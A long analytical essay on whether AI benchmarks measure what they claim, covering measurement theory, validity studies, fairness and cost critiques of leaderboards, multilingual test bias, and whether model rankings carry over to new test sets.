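Freiesleben and Zezulka start from a score and work towards a claim. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, start from the ability and work towards a score. They borrow a method from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring disputed ideas such as democracy and ideology. It separates four levels, which for mathematical ability might look like this:

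| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | Calculating, solving problems, proving theorems, finding new questions |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition that says what to observe | Solving school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, as shown by correct final answers |
| Instrument | The procedure for measuring it | A set of such problems and a program that compares each answer with the key |
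| Measurement | The result | 92% correct |

To measure an ability, researchers should define it, build a test that fits the definition, run the test and check whether the results make sense. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test without settling on a definition. The MATH paper, which introduces a set of competition problems, discusses problem-solving abilities, while the FrontierMath paper is concerned with contributions to mathematical research. People use both as tests of mathematical reasoning, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other without either test containing a mistake.

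A written definition makes it easier to see what people are arguing about. A teacher who objects that mathematical ability includes explaining a solution is disputing the definition, and needs no knowledge of programming to do so. An engineer may notice a fault in the instrument, such as a scoring program that rejects "1,000" when the key has "1000". Some faults are harder to spot. Earlier research found that models' scores on mathematical problems vary with how often particular numbers appear in their training data, so a score may partly reflect familiarity with the numbers.

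One objection is that current benchmarks more or less work and everyone uses them. Wallach and colleagues reply that this is no longer good enough when companies are putting AI into so many real settings, though they admit that changing the field's habits would take a lot of work. Their reply would be stronger with an example of a team that made a better decision by using the four levels. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) at least makes the proposal more concrete, with a template for writing definitions and a worksheet for checking them.

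### What benchmark makers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing to find out how often researchers define and validate what they measure. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, cut these to 522, and 29 experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring rule it used, and how the paper supported its claims.

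Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, so only about four in ten papers had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so most gave readers no help in judging whether a lead was due to chance. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and many borrowed questions from older benchmarks or human exams. Borrowed questions can carry over unwanted features. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles harder numbers.

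These percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The standard for evidence was also low, since authors could meet it by arguing that their design reflected what users wanted. But a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Bean and colleagues found gaps in GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, but still considered it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They doubted only the use of its scores to measure logical reasoning.

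### Testing the tests

The review shows what authors wrote about validity, not whether their benchmarks were valid. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity more directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks with technical problems and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, their rankings should be very similar to one another and less similar to those from benchmarks of something else.

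The reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they agreed about as closely with benchmarks of knowledge. For some safety qualities, such as refusing harmful requests, benchmarks of the same quality often disagreed. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if they scored answers the same way, and this predicted their similarity better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

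The most worrying case is BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that the passage does not say. A model that relies on stereotypes may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so they may be reporting better reasoning as a reduction in bias.

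General ability could explain some of the overlap. People who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well on arithmetic tests, even though the two abilities are different. Desai and colleagues did not separate general ability from more specific abilities, so they have not shown that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model. But they have shown that a win on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of an advantage in reasoning in particular. Their results do not count against every benchmark. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, ranked models much more like other tests of needless refusal than like any test of capability.

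### What people decide from scores

A flawed measure may still be good enough for the people who use it. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?* (2024). All of them had used benchmarks at work or had decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy.

All of them used benchmarks to compare models, and a low score counted for more than a high one. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. In research, a high score was often enough, and one team leader thought a paper that failed to beat the benchmark would not get published. People in product and policy work wanted more evidence before they relied on a model. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark.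 Another engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people.

The people happiest with benchmarks worked on speech recognition, where the score counts wrong words, which is still what they care about. A researcher in medical AI, by contrast, had found that multiple-choice results did not carry over to the clinic. This fits Raji and colleagues' argument for narrow tests. The study included 19 people, most of them men and some recruited through personal contacts, so it can't show how common any of these views is. But it plausibly explains why a score that settles an academic argument can leave a product manager undecided.

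### A high ceiling and a lower floor

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, but a product manager who wants to automate a routine job needs a model that is right almost every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures both. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem, and every model answered every question six times.

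Their measure of consistency is the chance that a model gets all four versions right four times each, which makes 16 right answers in a row. Suppose a model answers each version six times and makes one mistake, on the fourth version. Its accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to pick four of its six answers to the fourth version, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so its consistency on these four versions is 33%.

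The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their consistency averaged 86%. The gaps between models were also larger on consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency (92.4% against 63.0%). About three quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Kelly and colleagues contrast such mistakes with AI's recent progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. An employer can usually assume that a person who passes a hard exam can also count mugs, but can't assume this of a model.

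A model can have low consistency without being erratic. If Astra's mistakes had been spread at random, its accuracy of 97.8% would have meant a consistency of only about 70%. Its actual consistency was much higher because nearly all of its wrong answers were on a few questions that it failed every time. A user could learn to avoid those questions, or to check the answers to them, more easily than they could guard against random mistakes.

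The scores also exaggerate how often models would fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. They don't show that people are more reliable, either. Human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the other versions or asked them to repeat their answers. If their mistakes were independent, they would get four questions in a row right only about 68% of the time.

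### Rankings without a named ability

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this criticism and still think the contests are worthwhile. An engineer choosing between two designs needs to know which is better, but can manage without a name for what it is better at. Hardt likewise values rankings more than scores, and Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that ImageNet's rankings are good enough to track engineering progress. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* also offer some support, since ranking its 18 models by single-try accuracy instead of consistency would swap only two pairs of adjacent models.

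But a ranking does not show whether even the best model is good enough. Netflix never put the winning system from its competition into service. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's observation that 80% accuracy might be fine for classifying irises, but anyone planning to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%. A leaderboard could rank models reliably on either task even if none were accurate enough. Hardy and colleagues interviewed policy researchers who had the same difficulty, because they needed to know what a model could do regardless of how its rivals scored.

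Defenders who rely on rankings also have to stop claiming that a benchmark measures the ability it names, or find separate evidence that it does. If benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge put models in much the same order, the company at the top can fairly say its model is stronger overall, but not that it is better at reasoning in particular. Even this weaker claim depends on the ranking reflecting something users care about. Someone who picked the top model on BBQ to avoid bias might instead get the one that reasons best.

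## The case that leaderboards favour those who write the rules

A company at the top of a leaderboard gains publicity and customers even if the test does not measure what its name suggests. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that these gains go mainly to a few wealthy institutions, which also have the most influence over which tests count. They think this is unfair to smaller laboratories, researchers who work on neglected subjects, and people whose languages and ways of life seldom appear in the questions.

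### Four forms of oppression

Branford and Kraft take their framework from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used the word "oppression" broadly to cover any lasting social arrangement that holds a group back from developing its abilities, even if nobody set out to harm that group. They apply four of Young's five forms of oppression to benchmarking and mention the fifth, violence, only in passing.

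Exploitation, in Young's sense, happens when one group's work regularly turns into another group's gain. Academic researchers work to raise scores on public benchmarks because their careers depend on it, and they publish what they learn. A large company can then build the improvement into a product and sell it, which a university group usually can't. Branford and Kraft make similar complaints about the badly paid workers who write and label test questions, and about voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors' unpaid judgements help companies improve their models. They answer the objection that benchmarks are open to everyone by arguing that few institutions have the computers and customers to profit from the results. But the same is true of most published research. A drug company can profit from an academic chemist's paper, and few people would call the chemist exploited for that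 reason alone. The more distinctive complaint is that companies also influence which goals the academics pursue.

People are marginalised when a system of work has no use for them. Branford and Kraft apply the term to researchers who can't afford to compete, and to those whose work produces no score on a popular leaderboard, such as studies of how a model affects a particular community. These researchers may keep their jobs and go on publishing, but their colleagues treat their work as secondary. Adding more groups to existing benchmarks would not necessarily help. A company might add a language to its tests to claim wider coverage without giving its speakers a say in what counts as a good answer.

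In this framework, people are powerless when they take part in something without any authority over its terms. Any researcher may publish a benchmark, but few can persuade the rest of the field to use it. Branford and Kraft borrow a comparison with sport from Orr and Kang, in which a professional athlete may be highly skilled and still play by other people's rules. Young had workers without professional status in mind, and Branford and Kraft admit that well-qualified researchers do not fit her description neatly. Their other example, a business that chooses a model from a leaderboard, is more convincing because the business usually can't check the scores or question the method behind them. Lawmakers have begun to rely on such scores too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in several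 places, including its accuracy requirements for high-risk systems.

Cultural imperialism means treating a dominant group's experience as normal and everyone else's as an exception. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text. A program called Perspective API scores the answers, and researchers widely accepted its scores as the standard for toxicity despite its known biases. If the program wrongly rates a community's ordinary speech as toxic, a model that avoids that speech will score better.

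### A wrong without a wrongdoer

Branford and Kraft do not blame all this on dishonest people. A doctoral student reports a score on a popular benchmark because reviewers expect one, and reviewers expect it because it lets them compare papers. A company quotes the same benchmark because customers have heard of it. They are all behaving reasonably, but together they make the benchmark harder to replace. Young used the term "structural injustice" for the harm that comes from such ordinary behaviour.

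The political theorist Maeve McKeown later divided structural injustice into three types. It is pure if it arises from acceptable behaviour and nobody has the power to end it, avoidable if powerful people or organisations could change it but don't, and deliberate if they keep it going for their own gain. McKeown's example of an avoidable injustice is homelessness in rich countries, whose governments could end it. Branford and Kraft classify benchmarking as avoidable too. Nobody planned the system to cause harm, but the harm is no longer a surprise, and they think the largest companies, which sometimes pay for the tests, could change the system. Those companies therefore bear more responsibility than ordinary researchers.

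This conclusion combines facts with moral judgements. Evidence can show what it costs to compete, whose knowledge the tests cover and whether companies neglect what the tests leave out, but not that an unequal contest is unjust or that a company able to make it fairer has a duty to do so. "Avoidable" is partly a factual claim, because it implies that the companies could change the system, which Branford and Kraft assert more than they demonstrate. Someone could accept all their facts and still think "oppression" too strong a word for the disadvantages of a university researcher.

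### What a ranking by accuracy leaves out

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses introductory economics to make a less contentious version of the complaint. It compares the qualities that earn a model a high rank with the qualities that users want. Economists use "utility" to mean the benefit someone gets from a product. A user's utility from a language model rises with its accuracy, but also depends on its cost, its speed and how fairly it treats different groups of people. A typical leaderboard ranks by accuracy alone, which gives everything else a weight of zero.

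Suppose model A answers 92% of questions correctly and costs $10 per 1,000 questions, while model B answers 88% correctly and costs $1. The leaderboard puts A first. If a correct answer is worth v dollars to a user, the user's net gain from 1,000 questions is

1,000 × accuracy × v − cost

A law firm and a free homework site might value correct answers very differently:

| User | Value of a correct answer | Net gain from A | Net gain from B |
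|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | $1.00 | $910 | $879 |
| Homework site | $0.10 | $82 | $87 |

The law firm should choose A and the homework site should choose B, although they agree about all the facts. Model A gives 40 more correct answers for an extra $9, so it is the better buy only for users who value each extra correct answer at more than 22.5 cents. Considering fairness can also reverse the ranking. Suppose A's accuracy falls to 75% for speakers of a regional dialect, while B's falls only to 85%. A public agency that has to serve those speakers might prefer B even if both models were free.

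Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that leaderboards give developers little reason to build a model that is good enough but not the best. If a simple model scores 78%, a better one 81% and a huge one 92%, many users would welcome a small, fast model that scored 85%, but its developers could not claim a state-of-the-art result. They acknowledge that people build such models anyway. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its language understanding.

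No single ranking can suit every user, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to publish costs and similar figures that users can weigh for themselves. Some leaderboards now do this. *AstaBench* (2025), which ranks AI systems that assist with scientific research, reports each entry's cost in dollars, using a fixed price list so that later price changes do not distort the comparison.

The economic argument shows that an accuracy ranking serves some users badly, but such a ranking favours the people who write the rules only if they are also the people who care least about cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence by comparing models' error rates on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with the cost of running the test. In November 2025, closed models, whose owners do not release them for others to run, mostly had the lowest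 error rates. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offered much of the best value at low and middle prices. A ranking that counted cost would therefore favour different developers, though some of those are large companies too.

### The price of entry

Competing for first place takes a lot of money. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024. Only about a tenth of this paid for the final training of the models it released, and most of the rest went on experiments and other preparation. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, puts OpenAI's projected spending for 2025 at about $9 billion.

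Companies that follow the leaders can spend much less. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed spending $141 million and $216 million in a year, roughly 3% and 4% of OpenAI's 2024 figure. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can skip some experiments by learning what has already worked, though they consider three companies too few to confirm this. Even $141 million is more than most universities could afford. Poleg writes in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026.

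Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, and universities working on their own made one. The count may overstate the imbalance, because a state-of-the-art result is one way a model can qualify as notable. A university team that does good work without topping a leaderboard is less likely to have its model counted.

Testing has also become expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost at about $800 in fees to run one AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps, on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) finds that a single pass over one software-engineering benchmark can cost more than $2,200. At that price, testing 30 versions of a system would cost $66,000. On such benchmarks, few academic groups could afford hourly tests like those Wayne's laboratories ran.

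Gundlach and colleagues tracked prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Yet the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before answering. A small team can soon afford last year's best result, but by then the leaders are spending more to stay ahead. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending, so part of a top score may reflect a bigger budget rather than a better method.

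### Pressure from reviewers

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about how leaderboards affect their work. All three who studied language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the state of the art. The other five, who worked in areas such as privacy and user interface design, reported no such pressure. One researcher said reviewers sometimes asked why a paper had not used larger models, although an academic computing budget made that impossible. This is close to what Branford and Kraft mean by powerlessness, since the researcher had to meet a standard that suited people with far more money.

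Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show costs, more than wanted any other missing feature. This supports Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument. All eight preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. However, four wanted to know who the voters were, and one of the researchers worried about regional and cultural bias among them.

The study's title refers to its main finding, that all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as a rough guide. The study's own figures fit this poorly. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before they took part, only three described using one to narrow their choice of models, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers recruited through one Canadian university and personal referrals, so the study shows that the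 pressure exists but not how common it is.

### Whose knowledge the questions test

Some of Branford and Kraft's evidence about bias comes from an earlier study, *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025), which examined the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and the questions in 20 of the datasets. All but one of the 30 benchmarks were entirely in English. People helped write or label the material for 29 of them, but 17 of those 29 papers gave no information about who these people were. Thirteen of the 30 papers had an author from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

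Kraft and colleagues matched the people and places in the questions with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and counted details such as gender, religion and location. Men greatly outnumbered women in the datasets based on Wikipedia. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained words such as "he" or "man", and 49 contained words such as "she" or "woman". Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of 15 datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the United States made up 56% of the locations.

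These counts show that the questions are lopsided, but not why. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so its American slant may reflect who searches in English rather than the outlook of its makers. Kraft and colleagues wanted to test whether the makers' backgrounds were connected to the slant, but too few papers disclosed the necessary details.

A lopsided test does more harm when people use it worldwide. Developers often translate MMLU, the exam that Google highlighted at Gemini's launch, to test models in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to examine 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject, and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions tied to one culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and of those tied to one region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. One subject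 tests moral judgement by the standards of the United States. A Yoruba translation would still test knowledge of American morals, which may be of little use to a Nigerian.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in each language, once on the culture-dependent questions and once on the rest, and compared each ranking with the one on all 2,850 questions. On average, the culture-dependent questions produced 5.7 rank changes per language and the rest produced 3.4. Culture may not account for the whole difference. About 82% of the culture-dependent questions came from the humanities and social sciences, where models may rank differently for other reasons. There were also only 792 of them, compared with 2,058 others, so their ranking would probably have differed more from the overall one even if culture had no effect.

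Other researchers have compared translated tests with local ones. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found that local benchmarks had a correlation of 0.68 with local people's judgements of models, compared with 0.47 for translated ones. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) cites a smaller gap, between a Korean exam with a correlation of 0.94 and a translated MMLU with 0.86.

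*MultiLoKo* (2025) tested 11 models in 31 languages, using both locally written questions and questions translated from English. In some languages a model's score differed by up to 22 points between the two, but the ranking of the models did not change, as Hardt would expect. Translated questions could therefore be enough for a buyer who wants the best available model, but they could badly mislead someone deciding which languages need more work.

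A test given in many languages may mostly measure skills other than language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between models' scores on a multilingual mathematics benchmark and on a similar test in English. The reported significance level implies a sample of only about six models, so the figure is rough. If the pattern holds more widely, a company could climb a multilingual leaderboard by improving its model's mathematics, without improving the model's understanding of any language other than English.

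### What outsiders gain from public tests

Large models would be expensive even if nobody ranked them. Branford and Kraft call this argument a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their view, research seems unavoidably costly because the field equates progress with beating the top score, which may also narrow the methods researchers try. They are right that the field could give more credit to cheaper achievements, but OpenAI would still have a reason to spend billions on a model that customers wanted to buy. A different ranking could bring small teams more recognition without making the most capable models cheaper to build.

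Public tests also give little-known developers a way to be taken seriously, because outsiders have a reason to believe results from shared tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs*. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute, did about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger. The Allen Institute is also an awkward case for Branford and Kraft, because it shows that the people who write the tests are not always those with the most money. It can't match the spending of the largest companies, but it had an author on 13 of the 30 benchmark papers that Kraft and colleagues studied.

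Without public tests, reputation and personal contacts would probably count for more. Most of the people Sadeghi et al. interviewed already chose models on their colleagues' advice, and Church recalled how partisan reviewers were before shared tests existed. Researchers at famous institutions would lose little if the field returned to those habits.

Defenders can also point to regional benchmarks, which *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* found in 148 countries, but many of these are narrow or borrow their content from English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 recent benchmarks covering 219 languages. Counting each language in each dataset separately, it found that 56% of the tests were translations from English and 36% were original. The ten languages with the most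 digital material typically had tests for 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the least had tests for one to three. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest share of original material, because researchers there had built their own tests from scratch.

Branford and Kraft reply that such tests get little attention, so a company loses little by doing badly on them. They expect companies to work harder on neglected languages if the field treats those languages as central to progress. Their reasoning about incentives is plausible, but they don't identify a case in which companies improved their models for the people a benchmark represented because that benchmark had become prominent.

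## Whether rankings hold outside the test that produced them

Hardt's defence of benchmarks depends on the factual claim that a model which beats its rivals on one test will usually beat them on another. If that is true, the contests will identify the better models even if critics can find fault with every score, but otherwise a win may show little beyond how a model performs on one set of questions. The evidence is strong for image classifiers and weaker for language models, whose developers each choose their own training data.

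### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second ImageNet test set, on which models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the first. They collected pictures from Flickr, the site the original team had used, and kept to those uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked which belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture. The grids also included some of the original test pictures, so the researchers could measure how often workers accepted those and choose 10,000 new pictures with similar acceptance rates.

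The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new pictures, but the ranking barely changed. AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, came 64th on both sets. The first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but they had been only 0.4 points apart, and their scores on the new pictures were equal to one decimal place.

Luck could explain a drop of only about one point on a test of this size, and overfitting is an unlikely cause because newer models lost less than older ones. A straight line fits the results closely:

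new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Two models that were 10 points apart on the old pictures were therefore about 11 points apart on the new ones. When the same team rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set, it found a steeper slope of 1.69.

Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, they made another test set from the pictures that workers had accepted most often, and the models scored about two points higher on it than on the original. Both new sets came from the same pool of photographs and had correct labels, yet average accuracy on them differed by 14 points. The experiment could not rule out that overfitting had still lowered every model's score by the same number of points, but an equal loss would not change the ranking.

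Kaggle's secret test sets allow a more direct check. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared public scores with final scores on the secret sets in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But Blum and Hardt mention numerous complaints about overfitting on Kaggle's forums, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows contests in which public and secret scores were far apart.

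The overall order of entries carries over to new test data more reliably than first place does. In the 57 contests that Lemus and Marshall studied, the public leader won only about half the time, although public and final scores were almost perfectly correlated. *MS MARCO* (2021), which analyses a leaderboard for search systems, reports that the top entry on 5,793 public queries would be expected to come third or fourth on 45 private ones, depending on the scoring rule. With so few private queries, luck could easily cause a drop of that size.

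### Unrelated pictures

A rebuilt test set shows whether results hold for similar pictures, but Hardt's claim also requires them to hold for dissimilar ones, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this with ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but differs in almost everything else. It has 1,000 categories, none of which appears in ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. The pictures come from a huge public collection of captioned web images. A program chose those whose captions resembled the category's dictionary definition, and no person checked the labels, so many are wrong.

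Salaudeen and Hardt took nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new pictures. To avoid favouring any of them, they gave each design the same budget for training and adjustment. Accuracy ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. The relative gains also matched, with the best design about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

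Nine designs can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so this was not chance. It was also a fairly easy case, because Salaudeen and Hardt picked influential designs that each marked a notable change, and designs that differ so much are easier to rank than close rivals. The two tests also share a task, which is to sort web photographs into 1,000 categories.

Other researchers found weaker agreement when they varied the designs or the task. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 network designs on ImageNet and several other datasets. ImageNet was a decent guide to the best design on many of these datasets, but on three of them some of the best ImageNet designs did extremely badly. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) looked at images collected for practical purposes rather than taken from the web. For designs newer than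 VGG, a network from 2014, a gain of 10 points on ImageNet went with a gain of less than half a point on most of the datasets. The gain was about one point on photographs from wildlife cameras and about three on microscope images of proteins. A team that switched to a newer network because it ranked higher on ImageNet might have gained almost nothing on the other tasks.

Agreement also depends on how people train the networks. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) used networks to extract features from the pictures in 12 other datasets, then fitted a simple classifier to those features. ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the other datasets when the researchers trained all the networks themselves, but at 0.37, too weak to rule out chance, when they used the versions published by the networks' makers. The makers had used different training methods, some of which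 raised the ImageNet score while making the features less useful for other datasets.

### Practising for the exam

Language models differ in their training much more than the networks that competed on ImageNet did. Those networks all started from the same training pictures, so a better score pointed to a better method. Developers of language models choose their own text and know which tests their customers will look at. When one model outscores another, an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether it learns better or was trained on more material similar to the test.

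In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tried to separate the two explanations. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding exam-style questions to the training text or choosing the text that gives the best benchmark results. This differs from contamination, where the test's own questions get into the training data. Similarly, a student who has worked through practice papers has an advantage over one who has never seen the format, even if neither has seen the real exam. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as cheating, and doubt that anyone could ban it.

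They tested 56 models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Google highlighted at Gemini's launch, and GSM8K, the school word problems. From late 2023, developers' reports began to describe practices that could amount to training on the test task, so they divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. They then estimated the gap between the two groups with this equation:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

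Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the point where models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage when computing power is equal. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, before testing, they trained every model on the same practice material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematical problems. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards, θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both tests. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 model families, which had looked very different, now performed about equally well for the same computing power.

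The result alone does not prove that practice caused the original gap, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to create a similar gap using only the older models. They trained one copy of each model on practice questions. The trained copies beat the originals by about as much as newer models had beaten older ones, and training both groups further removed the difference.

They also changed the format of the questions. MMLU lists four answers and asks the model to choose one. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally show only the question, and a program checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage on either. Rewriting these benchmarks in MMLU's format gave newer models a large advantage, and rewriting MMLU in the other format removed the advantage they had there. Memorising the questions would not produce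 this pattern, because they were the same in both formats. The newer models were better at taking multiple-choice tests and did not necessarily know more.

The rankings also changed when the models had equal practice. The average model moved 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one model moved 21 places. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the ranking as the reliable part of a benchmark.

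Skill at multiple choice is of little use outside exams, so the MMLU gap mostly misled people. But a model that has practised hundreds of thousands of word problems like those in GSM8K may really be better at them, and a parent looking for a homework helper has no reason to discount that improvement. The GSM8K gap is misleading mainly when people take it as evidence that newer models learn more from the same amount of computing.

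Developers can also choose training text to suit particular tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained more than 500 models and selected text that resembled the practice questions published with popular benchmarks, while removing anything that overlapped with the test questions. This worked as well as the best existing selection methods did with 1.8 to 2.8 times more computing power. Models trained this way led on the targeted tests but lost some of their broader abilities, so a developer could rank higher with a model that was worse at other things.

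### Equal practice for every model

If unequal practice distorts rankings, giving models equal practice should make the rankings from different tests agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, checked this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark twice, first as released and then after training every model on that benchmark's practice questions.

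They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so, ignoring ties, two typical tests disagreed on roughly 440 pairs before the practice and 220 after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before the practice, even tests of the same subject often disagreed. The two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

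Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the extra training did not create the agreement by making the models more alike. Before giving the models any practice, they took the ones that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions and ranked them by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025. This ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (average tau of 0.78), so something already in the models seems to have determined the order.

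After the models had equal practice, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in their scores, up from 70%, and it closely tracked the amount of computing used in training. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a 200-fold difference. Tests can easily agree that a model 200 times larger is better. But buyers usually want to choose between a few leading models of similar strength, and an average over all 61 models is weak evidence of whether tests agree on those.

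The practice is also hard to apply where the commercial stakes are highest. Some companies do not make it easy for outsiders to train their models, and many recent benchmarks come without practice questions. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for the first problem and want benchmark makers to supply the missing questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a method that needs no separate training data and that also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together. Evaluators using it would still need permission to alter the model.

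Zhang and colleagues say their method measures potential, meaning what a model can do after further training. That suits an engineer who plans to adapt a model, but someone who will use it without further training needs the ordinary ranking, which changes from test to test. Hardt's claim therefore holds up better for choosing a model to build on than for choosing a finished product.

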